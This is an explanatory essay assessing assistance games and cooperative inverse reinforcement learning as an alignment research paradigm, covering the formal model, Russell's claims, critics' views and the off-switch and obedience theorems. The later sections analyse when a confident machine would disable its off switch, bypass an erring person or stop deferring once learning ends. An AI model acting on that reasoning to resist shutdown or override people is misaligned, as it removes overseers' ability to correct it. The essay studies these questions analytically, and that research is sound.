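# Assistance games defended as a research paradigm rather than a complete solution

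## What an assistance game is, and what it means to defend it as a paradigm

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share a goal only the person knows. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have studied such games since 2016. Most AI systems start from an objective that a designer has written down, but the machine in an assistance game has to infer the person's goal from her actions and help her while it is still learning.

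*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft. A person has a plan for a house, and an assistant can place and break blocks in the same world but has never seen the plan. The person marks out the edge of the foundation, and the assistant digs it. When she starts on the roof, the assistant infers its shape and continues building it while she works elsewhere. If the assistant has built the walls too high, she breaks one of the surplus blocks and it removes the others.

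### The formal model

An assistance game has a set of states S. In the house game, a state records which block sits in which cell and where the two players stand. The human has a set of actions A_H, and the assistant has a set A_R (R for robot). The set Θ contains every goal the human might have. Each element θ, called the reward parameters, fully describes one goal, which in the house game is one finished house. Before play begins, a starting state and a θ are drawn from a distribution p(s_1, θ) that both players know. Only the human sees θ.

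At each step, both players act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions. In the house game, both players get +1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, no matter who placed it.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), can use the current state and the goal. The assistant's policy, π_R(a_R | h), can use only the history h, which is the record of states and actions so far. The pair's score is its expected joint return:

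J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

This is the total reward over all time steps t, averaged over the goals the person might have and the ways the game might go. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, although the game's definition mentions neither aim. Since the players never disagree about what is good, anything that goes wrong between them results from the machine's ignorance. The game therefore doesn't cover a machine that picked up some other goal of its own during training.

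### What the assistant has to assume

The distribution over θ is the assistant's prior, the probability it gives to each possible goal before seeing the person act. After each action, the assistant updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely the action would be if the person had that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. To do this, the assistant needs a human model (some papers call it an observation model), an assumed rule linking what people want to what they do.

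Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes ninety of one item or fifty of each. It starts with a uniform prior over θ. Suppose it assumes that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. If the robot sees her make two staples, it can rule out values of 1/3 and above, and the average of the remaining values is 1/6. Because the robot will learn nothing more before the game ends, its best course is to act as though θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

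What the robot learns from the same act depends on its model of the human. If the robot assumes that she simply makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment, two staples mean only that θ is below 1/2, and the average rises to 1/4. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's change of belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done under other goals, as well as on the action it saw.

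A best response, such as the robot's choice of staples, is the policy that earns the most expected reward against a given policy of the other player. The human can respond to the robot too. Suppose that in the office-supplies game a person has θ = 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better. If she makes two staples, the robot makes ninety more, and the pair earns 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot responds with fifty of each and the pair earns 51. She does better by acting against her immediate preference in order to inform the robot. Making two staples becomes the better choice only when θ falls below 41/92, the point where 92(1 − θ) = 51, which is the boundary Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report for optimal play by both sides. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of inferring a reward from behaviour, misses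 this because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her.

Computing a best response means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts step by step while part of the situation stays hidden. Once the human's policy is fixed, she becomes in effect part of the environment, and the hidden part is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that choosing both policies together reduces to a POMDP in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. They cautioned that finding the best pair of policies presumes that someone can program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person. The assistant will face whatever policy people actually follow, and the human model is its guess at that policy.

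The guess or the prior can be wrong in a way that further evidence does not correct, which is called misspecification. Suppose the person in the office wants rubber bands. No θ between 0 and 1 describes her, and a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. More observation only makes the robot more confident in some wrong mixture of paperclips and staples. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that wrongly infers which door a person wants open. They attribute such failures to people not behaving as the model assumes or to a faulty list of candidate goals.

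One such choice is how rational the robot should assume the human to be. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption about the human demonstrator and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew θ. The loss was smallest when the robot assumed a middling level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the demonstration, while one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many goals that share the same best path.

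### How it differs from reward learning

In reward learning, engineers first estimate a reward function from human feedback and then train a system to maximise that estimate as if it were fixed and correct. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language-model assistants. People judge a model's responses, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of responses they prefer.

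In the house example, suppose the feedback so far leaves a 60% chance that the person wants a flat roof and a 40% chance that she wants a pitched one (the numbers are invented). Each roof takes twenty blocks, and the two share no blocks. A system that maximises a fixed estimate builds the flat roof at once, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. An assistant that plays the game well digs the foundation, which both houses need, waits until the person lays the first block of the roof, and then finishes the roof she has begun. The pair earns the full reward of 20. Both systems start from the same beliefs, but the assistant has a reason to wait because the assistance game includes the person's next move.

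An engineer could gather more feedback and retrain the first system, and in practice developers do keep collecting feedback. But then the engineer decides whether more information is worth having, whereas in the assistance game that decision is part of what the assistant optimises.

Laidlaw and colleagues make two criticisms of RLHF. Annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception, and a system scored one response at a time has little reason to ask clarifying questions. In the formal model of an assistance game, the score depends on θ rather than on anyone's rating, so fooling the person earns nothing. But to train a system this way, someone has to supply θ. For houses, a dataset of finished buildings is enough, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that test cases could serve for a coding task. It is much less clear what could serve for everything a person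 wants.

### Where the model came from

The idea is older than its use in alignment. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) were thinking about software that helps someone find a folder on a computer. They called their model a hidden-goal Markov decision process, a name Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had already used. The central idea, a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal, appeared even earlier, in a conference paper by Fern and colleagues with the same title as the 2014 article. This work models the user as a fixed policy, which need not be a good one. The user does not adapt to the assistant, so she never deliberately teaches it anything.

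In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which made the human a player in the game. They offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's objective match the one people really have. Hadfield-Menell later told AXRP, a podcast on AI existential risk research, that he regards CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games. He said the game people will actually have to play with advanced systems has many people in it, goals that change, and much more hidden information. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, presented the approach to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rohin Shah summarised the book and some of the papers behind it for the Alignment Newsletter.

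### Two standards

People who argue about assistance games often hold them to different standards. In *is cirl a promising agenda*, a LessWrong thread, one contributor who likes CIRL still calls it a first step with many unsolved problems. Whether that description is praise or a dismissal depends on what one thinks CIRL is for.

A complete solution is a method that, if followed, yields a safe advanced AI system. Evidence that assistance games are a complete solution would include a procedure that engineers could carry out on very capable systems, with a way to get the prior and the human model, and some reason to think that small mistakes in either would have small consequences. Evidence against the claim is much easier to find, since one necessary step that nobody knows how to perform is enough.

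A research paradigm is a problem statement with shared tools that yields answerable questions and cumulative results. It promises less than a complete solution, but it still has to meet some standards, or its defenders could use the label to dismiss any objection. It must pose the right problem, produce results and make its limits clear.

The choice of problem is the hardest of these to test. An assistance game can represent things that a fixed reward leaves out, such as a person making an unwanted paperclip to teach the robot. But the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in the same LessWrong thread, objects that a rule for converging on a desirable goal merely restates the problem of specifying one. He has a strong case if specifying a correct human model turns out to be as hard as specifying the right objective.

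Results are easier to check. They should build on one another, and people other than those who proposed the model should find them worth extending. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) builds on the 2016 reduction, solves the resulting problem with exponentially less computation, and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. This work is cumulative, but it comes from much the same group. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, lists five outputs. Anca Dragan or Stuart Russell, who both co-wrote the CIRL paper, co-wrote four of them. So the line of research is active, but the list is weak evidence that the wider field has adopted it.

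One test of the paradigm is whether its own researchers find and publish its limits or leave that to critics. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) challenged CIRL's assumption that people already know what they want, and studied a robot helping someone who is still finding out. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game and proved a bound on how well any efficient algorithm can do. It would count against the paradigm if such findings changed nothing in later work, or if after many years the results still applied only to machines that nobody builds.

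Critics raise four objections. Any one of them, if correct, would show that assistance games are not a complete solution, but they could still survive as a paradigm if researchers can turn the objection into a question and make progress on it.

- The assumptions are too strong, because the good behaviour depends on a correct prior and a correct human model, and nobody has either.
- Deference ends when learning ends: a machine that has learned all it expects to learn about its goal no longer has a reason to defer to people, an objection known as fully updated deference, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) tries to put in plain terms.
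- The games are too hard to solve, since tracking a belief over every goal a person might have, and planning under it, quickly outgrows any computer as the goals and the environment become realistic.
- Deep learning gives no place to install the model, because training selects a network by how it behaves on the training examples, and many networks that behave well there do not reason about an uncertain human goal at all.

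## What the proponents say they are claiming

Stuart Russell has made larger claims for assistance games than anyone else. He leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that has produced much of the work on them. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) begins by criticizing what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and count it as intelligent to the extent that it achieves that objective. He thinks this model fails outside the laboratory because nobody can write down everything people care about, and a capable machine will pursue whatever objective engineers give it.

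The book proposes three principles instead, which Russell repeats in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

The assistance game expresses these principles mathematically as the shared reward, the prior over θ and the human model. The first principle leaves the machine with no interests of its own. Russell contrasts the machine with an employee, who needs some incentive to act in the employer's interest.

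The second principle achieves little without the third. If nothing can ever reduce the machine's uncertainty, it can average the reward over all the goals it considers possible,

R̄(a) = Σ p(θ) R(a; θ),

and maximise that average exactly as it would a fixed objective. Averaging is no longer enough once more evidence may arrive, as the choice between a flat and a pitched roof showed. So Russell locates the main difference between the two models in the preference information that reaches the machine while it is running.

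### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell uses "provably beneficial" for a system with a proof, under stated assumptions, that its behaviour serves human preferences. In *Human Compatible* he sketches the sort of theorem he would like to have one day. Its premises would describe the machine's components, their connections to each other and to the world, and the learning algorithms inside them. Its conclusion would be that the machine very probably behaves almost as well, by human lights, as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. One way to write that conclusion is

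P(V_best − V_machine ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here V_machine is the value to people of what the machine does, V_best is the value of the best behaviour possible on equivalent hardware, and ε and δ are small numbers. V_best is limited to equivalent hardware because perfect behaviour is almost certainly beyond any computer. The theorem allows a small chance of failure because a learning machine can be unlucky in what it observes. Russell also wants the result to hold however intelligent the components become.

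He adds that nobody is close to proving such a theorem for a really intelligent machine in the real world. He also warns that a proof from false axioms is a proof about an imaginary world. He compares this with structural engineering, where engineers often assume that beams are perfectly rigid. The assumption is false, but it does little harm when the forces would bend a real beam only slightly. He worries, for example, about the assumption that a machine's program is cleanly separate from the world it acts on. Cryptographers have met a similar problem, since a cipher can be secure on paper while the device running it leaks the key through its power consumption.

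The beam is a good comparison, except that an engineer can calculate how far a beam will bend, and therefore how much error the assumption of rigidity introduces. The equivalent for an assistance game would be to calculate how much value is lost because of a given error in the human model. Nobody knows how to do this for realistic models of people.

Some critics would reject the theorem even if Russell proved it. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody has shown the control of superintelligent machines to be possible even in principle, and that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. No guarantee about a machine that learns from uncertain evidence, including one with an ε and a δ, would meet that standard, so the objection gives no reason to prefer another approach over assistance games.

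### The difficulties Russell lists himself

Much of *Human Compatible* concerns what the three principles leave open. The third principle requires the machine to infer preferences from behaviour, but people act within plans that are parts of larger plans. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, noted in his summary of the book that he was not considering whether to become a fireman as he wrote it, so a machine that took his typing as a considered rejection of firefighting would learn something false.

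Words need interpretation too. Someone who asks for coffee presumably believes there is some nearby at a normal price. If there isn't, the machine should check with her before it walks hundreds of miles to get it.

Preferences themselves raise further problems. A person may enjoy an experience less than she later remembers enjoying it, and it's unclear whether the machine should serve the experience or the memory. Preferences also change, so a machine might satisfy people by making their preferences easier to satisfy. Russell thinks the algorithms that select social media content already do something like this by making users more predictable, and therefore easier to get clicks from.

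The two-player game doesn't determine what a machine should do when more than one person is involved. If Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, a machine that served only Harriet might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Laws against such tricks would have loopholes, and a very capable machine would find them. A machine that gave equal weight to everyone's preferences would leave for Somalia, where its help would do more good, so nobody would buy one. In the essay, Russell also raises the problems of evil people's preferences, goods that people value only for having more of them than their neighbours, and the long-standing difficulty of comparing one person's preferences with another's. He also has no solution for people who would build a different kind of machine, and he notes that efforts to contain malware have had little success.

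Russell would not make these admissions if he thought he had a complete solution. But many of them concern problems outside the game with one person and one machine, so a reader could conclude that he regards that case as nearly settled. Shah got the impression from the book that, with one human and one robot, safety only required the machine to optimise the right objective. Shah himself expected other problems to remain.

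Some items on the list have since become research questions. CHAI (2022) reported studying people who are uncertain about their own preferences, people who give noisy and partial rewards, and machines that only partly obey. Six years after the original paper, it described its work with real human players as "first forays". CHAI also reported a formal demonstration that many settings studied by other safety groups fit within the assistance-game framework. This supports using the framework as a common language, but a framework that fits so many settings also rules out less.

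### Whether Russell's claim grew or shrank

In conference slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) proposed defining a formal problem, assuming that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and proving that the human is better off with the robot than without it. He labelled this result a "desired theorem". He then planned to move the framework gradually towards reality.

Two years later, Russell (2019) dropped the word "desired" and wrote "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" under a diagram of the off-switch game. This game is a small model in which a machine can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. In slides from 2020, Russell contrasted the standard model, where a better AI brings a worse outcome, with his own, where "The better the AI, the better the outcome!"

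It would be unfair to read too much into these slides, since slides leave out qualifications. The 2019 theorem is about the small model in the diagram, and his prose is more careful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that a robot that solves an assistance game has "non-negative value" to people, meaning that they are no worse off for having it. This depends on assumptions about the prior, including its support (the set of goals to which it gives some probability). The slides called the incentive to permit shutdown positive, but the essay calls it only non-negative. Critics emphasize the case where it is zero.

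By July 2024 the claim had changed in two ways. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that provably beneficial systems were the only way for people to keep control of machines more capable than themselves, apart from having no computers at all. He also wanted systems built so well that they would need no testing. That goes further than *Human Compatible*, in which the engineer removes unrealistic assumptions until the rest seem true enough and then tests the system in the real world.

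Russell was more modest about what assistance games had achieved. He said he thought one could prove, under certain assumptions, that people would be happy with the result, but admitted that researchers were not ready to recommend replacing ChatGPT with an assistance-game solver. He mentioned failures that appear only when the players cannot see everything, and a conjecture, not yet properly formulated, that many machines helping many people would not interfere with each other. He also recommended two other lines of work: building AI from components that engineers understand, and restricting a system to choosing valid steps in a mathematical proof.

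His request to companies was also narrower. In the 2024 talk, he treated "safe" as too vague a property to prove and proposed that developers prove only that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. This would prove much less than the theorem in the book, since a machine that did nothing would cross no red lines but would not be beneficial.

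Russell increasingly insisted that the world needs proofs, but still said that work on assistance games had not yet produced the ones that matter.

### How others near the programme describe it

Rohin Shah described assistance games as "math poetry about what we want" and coherent extrapolated volition as English poetry on the same subject. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In Shah's view, neither explains how to build a friendly machine, because that depends on how the machine gets its abilities.

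He thought that a machine with exactly the right observation model and the right space of possible rewards would do many of the things people hope for from a corrigible system, one disposed to accept correction. But nobody knows how to specify either, so he said that assistance games are not a solution to alignment. He also worried that safety margins were narrow, and that a small error in the observation model might lead to a slightly wrong reward and then to a catastrophe. He was unsure how likely this was, because human behaviour provides a great deal of evidence that people do not want to be killed. If narrow margins had been the only problem, he would still have wanted a large part of the field to work on assistance games.

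Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games himself was that they need explicit probabilities over an enormous range of possible rewards, and he expected researchers to build general AI before they had good techniques for that. He considered the founding paper's algorithm and its results about teaching to be examples of what the formalism allows, interesting but not central to alignment, and he believed that most people at CHAI agreed.

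Lawrence Chan, lead author on the 2019 work on people who are still finding out what they want, gave a similar account in response to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 post on the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky. He was then a doctoral student at CHAI, with Russell among his advisers, and he stressed that he spoke only for himself. Chan took the off-switch result as a description of why people want corrigibility, not as an algorithm to implement. In his account, people want to be able to turn a machine off because they suspect that it won't do what they want. He would rather have methods that still work when the designers have got the machine "a fair bit wrong".

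Chan also roughly estimated that fewer than half of CHAI's members focused on the risks of general AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those were working on CIRL. By that estimate, fewer than one in eight members of the group most closely identified with the idea were working on it.

Chan also reported that another student had run an informal survey at CHAI, in which two-thirds sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. It's hard to learn much from this because Chan did not say what the question was or how many students answered, and two-thirds could mean four people out of six. The result also doesn't show which views the students agreed with. A student could share Yudkowsky's view that the machine may stop deferring and still think the framework worth studying. Chan felt that the two sides were often talking past each other and that Russell's beliefs were more nuanced than the debate suggested.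 Still, the survey makes it unlikely that Russell's students all shared his confidence.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 paper, had taken a similar position in his 2021 interview with AXRP. He called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. As he explained, a researcher assumes that the person follows one strategy and the machine another, adds assumptions about the environment and the possible goals, and works out how well the pair does. The analysis can expose fragile ways of communicating goals, but it does not provide a method for building a system that avoids them.

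In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. A system capable enough to be a threat, he said, would have to keep track of uncertainty that existing methods of inference could not handle. He therefore called for heavy investment in research on estimating uncertainty about what people value. He was more hopeful about ordinary products. For instance, a social media company might be able to give its recommendation system a richer goal than collecting clicks.

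The interview is better evidence of what the programme's proponents claim than the survey is, because in it Hadfield-Menell was describing the limits of his own programme. The testimony is less favourable on the separate question of whether the programme is a productive paradigm, since Shah and Chan both praised the formalism but chose to work on something else.

### The charge of irrelevance

An online essay on AI policy asserted that Russell's agenda "is now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and linked to Shah's review of *Human Compatible* and to comments by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. A commenter followed the Turner link to a general page, where the only relevant remark he could find criticised CIRL without calling it irrelevant. Shah's review did not support the assertion either, and described a paper that did something similar to CIRL with deep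 reinforcement learning.

Shah himself then objected that he did not hold the view the essay attributed to him, and that it made no sense to cite his review for it. *Human Compatible* had called for a change in the whole way people do AI, and had criticized the practice of writing down fixed rewards by hand. Shah pointed out that RLHF had since changed that practice dramatically, and that researchers at CHAI had done a lot of the early work on RLHF. He thought this reflected well on Russell.

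Shah divided the problem into deciding what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, and making the system do it, for which deep learning is one method. Under this division, assistance games and deep learning are compatible, and Shah had co-written a paper that used deep reinforcement learning to solve assistance games. He also saw the chatbots of the time as a successful prediction, because they behaved much more like assistants than like autonomous agents. But he doubted that the work on CIRL had done much to bring them about, so in hindsight he thought the research less useful. He considered making AI systems do what they should the more pressing part of the problem, and accepted that it was fair to describe him as mildly against further work on assistance games.

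The commenter also asked Turner, who replied that he did think the agenda mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". The commenter disagreed. So the essay described Turner's view correctly but not Shah's, and two opinions are hardly enough to show how the agenda is "widely seen".

Shah's point about RLHF supports Russell's diagnosis more than his remedy. RLHF removes the hand-written reward, but the system still maximises a fixed estimate. Russell did not present language models as a success for his ideas. In the 2024 talk he argued that training a system to imitate people is likely to give it human goals, which it then pursues for itself instead of helping people with theirs. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it.

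Much of the disagreement over relevance depends on a forecast about technology. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thought it likely that within a decade the field would move away from systems trained end to end by deep learning and back towards modular ones built on logic and probability, which a designer could give an explicit prior over human goals. Four years later this shift has not happened, and the most capable systems are still large neural networks. Shah said that he would have been excited to work on assistance games if general AI had seemed likely to arrive through explicit planning and search. With deep learning, he saw no way to ensure that the trained network would reason as an assistance game requires.

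### Whether people have a utility function at all

Another objection concerns the mathematics. An assistance game assumes that some θ correctly describes the person, and each θ determines a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026, first appeared in December 2025) points out that an assistance game can express uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one.

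Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality are often incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so it either ranks one of any two outcomes above the other or makes them exactly equal.

Suppose a mayor cannot decide whether her town should build a library or a clinic. Someone then offers a small donation towards the library, and she still cannot decide. If she had valued the two projects exactly equally, the donation would have settled the matter. A machine that models her with a utility function may interpret her hesitation as a near tie, with some noise in her behaviour, and choose between the projects on the basis of a trivial sum.

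Russell offers something like an answer in *If We Succeed*, which recalls a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms, such as preferring A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C, can be treated as maximising the expected value of a utility function. On this view, a utility function is a compact description of consistent preferences, and nobody needs to have one in her head. But the theorem can't settle the dispute, because one of its axioms is that the person can rank any two options, which Berlin denied.

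Russell also allows for people who are imperfectly rational, who don't know their own preferences, or whose preferences change. In the first two cases, he still assumes the person has definite preferences that she expresses badly or has yet to discover. Changing preferences are harder, and Russell lists them as an open problem. None of these cases covers the mayor, who may know her own mind and still have no ranking to report.

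A visitor to CHAI's annual workshop had raised a related worry with Shah, asking what it would mean for a machine to help a rainforest, whose plants and animals compete and share no goal. Shah replied that helping something seems to make sense only if one can see it as pursuing a goal. He conceded that a reward function might describe such a goal poorly, and that CIRL was clearly wrong to assume that a person's reward never changes. But he said that every model is wrong somewhere, and that before he worried he wanted to hear exactly how the machine would misbehave, of which the mayor's donation is one possible example.

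In the formal model, this is misspecification, because the true description of the person is missing from Θ, just as it was for the office worker who wanted rubber bands. One repair is to let Θ contain incomplete rankings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds to the objection as a paradigm ought to, by keeping Russell's three principles and arguing for incomplete preferences within them.

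Spizzirri doubts that such repairs are enough. A machine with an incomplete ranking still has to act, so it must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. He says asking about every decision would not scale. That is true, but the machine would need to ask only when its ranking did not settle a high-stakes choice, and deferring in such cases is close to what Russell wants.

Spizzirri also objects that an assistance game turns facts about how people behave into instructions about how a machine ought to behave. It does, but Russell makes that choice openly in his first principle. Spizzirri makes the same objection to RLHF and to methods that train a model on written principles, and he grants that Russell's approach improves on systems that optimise a fixed target.

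### A claim from the start, or a retreat

The early texts mostly don't promise a complete solution, which suggests that the proponents didn't settle for a paradigm only after critics found gaps. The 2016 paper offered a formal definition of the problem and warned that nobody can program the human player. In slides from the following year, Russell described a theorem he hoped to prove and a framework still some distance from reality. *Human Compatible* lists its own open problems at length. Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as an analytical tool before the 2022 debate to which Chan was responding.

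The slides of 2019 and 2020 are the best evidence that proponents claimed more than a research paradigm. An audience that saw only those slides could reasonably have concluded that someone had proved advanced AI safe. One critic complained that Russell sounded far more confident than the work justified, and estimated that CIRL accounted for less than 5% of alignment's conceptual work. Shah replied that Russell says plainly in the book how much remains unsolved, and that he was writing for a general public that does not expect every claim to be hedged.

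Shah compared the framework to the rocket equation, saying that someone who wants to reach the Moon should be excited to discover the equation even if 99% of the problem remains. He also asked the critic how likely a serious attempt at the assistance paradigm was to fail because of one objection the critic had cited. Shah estimated about 50%, and said that if there were no other objections, those odds would make the paradigm obviously worth pursuing.

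Russell claims more than "paradigm, not solution" suggests. In the 2024 talk, he said he had spent more than a decade looking for a mathematical problem whose solution people would be guaranteed to welcome, however well the machine solved it. He offers the assistance game as such a problem, at least in principle and under certain assumptions. Hadfield-Menell's analytical tool can be useful without meeting that condition, but Russell's claim fails if a machine that solves the game very well might do something terrible.

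## What the theorems on switching off prove, and what they assume

The diagram on Russell's 2019 slide shows the off-switch game from *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The game addresses the worry that a machine will resist being switched off. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

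In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. If the machine ends up off, the payoff is 0. As in every assistance game, the person and the machine receive the same payoff.

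### Why the machine would leave its switch alone

Suppose the person is rational, so that she lets the action go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). A machine that decides alone has to choose before it learns U. The best it can do is act if the average is positive and otherwise switch itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0:

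E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So the machine never expects to do worse by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the gap between the two sides Δ, the machine's incentive to let her switch it off, and show that it is strictly positive whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The same reasoning proves the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

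Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down a tree. If it does, the owner gains 10 if she wants more light and loses 20 if she loves the tree, and the robot puts the chances at 70% and 30%. Cutting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot asks first, she will stop it if she loves the tree, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The extra 6 depends on her choice being linked to what the action is worth. If she let the action through with some probability q whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than max(E[U], 0), so the robot would do at least as well by deciding without her.

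Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to get the same behaviour by adding terms to a machine's reward, but at best they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the machine's own goal gives it a positive reason to wait.

### What changes when the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she loves the tree. Asking is then worth

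0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε.

This is more than 1 as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the robot is unsure enough that even a very unreliable owner is worth asking. If the robot is 95% confident that she wants the light, cutting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε, so asking is better only if ε is below about 9.5%.

| Robot's probability that she wants the light | Cutting at once | Asking an owner who never errs | Asking pays while her error rate is below |
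|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never |

In the last row, the robot gives zero probability to her loving the tree. If she never errs, cutting and asking are worth the same, so the robot has no incentive to ask. If she errs at all, the robot does better to bypass her. Whether she actually loves the tree makes no difference to this calculation. When she reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a machine with no doubt about U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

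They don't regard every such case as a failure. In their example, a toddler is riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

They also study a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

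Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, and its slope π′ measures how strongly her choice responds to the action's value. C is the event that she overrides what the machine would have done alone. The first term is the value gained because her corrections are informative, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the value that would be lost if her corrections were random.

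Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how useful a machine would be to a population of customers and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, not when it was as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the machine more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges another limit in its conclusion. In the game, the machine's only source of information about U is the person's decision about the switch. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide what to do. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection about machines that have finished learning.

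### Obedience to a person who is sometimes wrong

The original game assumes the machine is uncertain but doesn't model how it became so. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to use a person's orders to learn what she wants. In each round she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else.

The theorems prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. If she is, the robot can infer from each order that her goal is one for which that order is best. The order is then best under every goal that remains possible, so it is also best on average. If she sometimes errs, a robot that has seen enough orders can work out what she wants and notice when an order doesn't fit. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for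 her.

All this assumes that the robot has the right list of features she might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions per round, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a list that was too short or too long. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still ended up doing as well as possible. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been, because it treated orders that served a missing feature as mistakes, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure should err toward a list that is too long.

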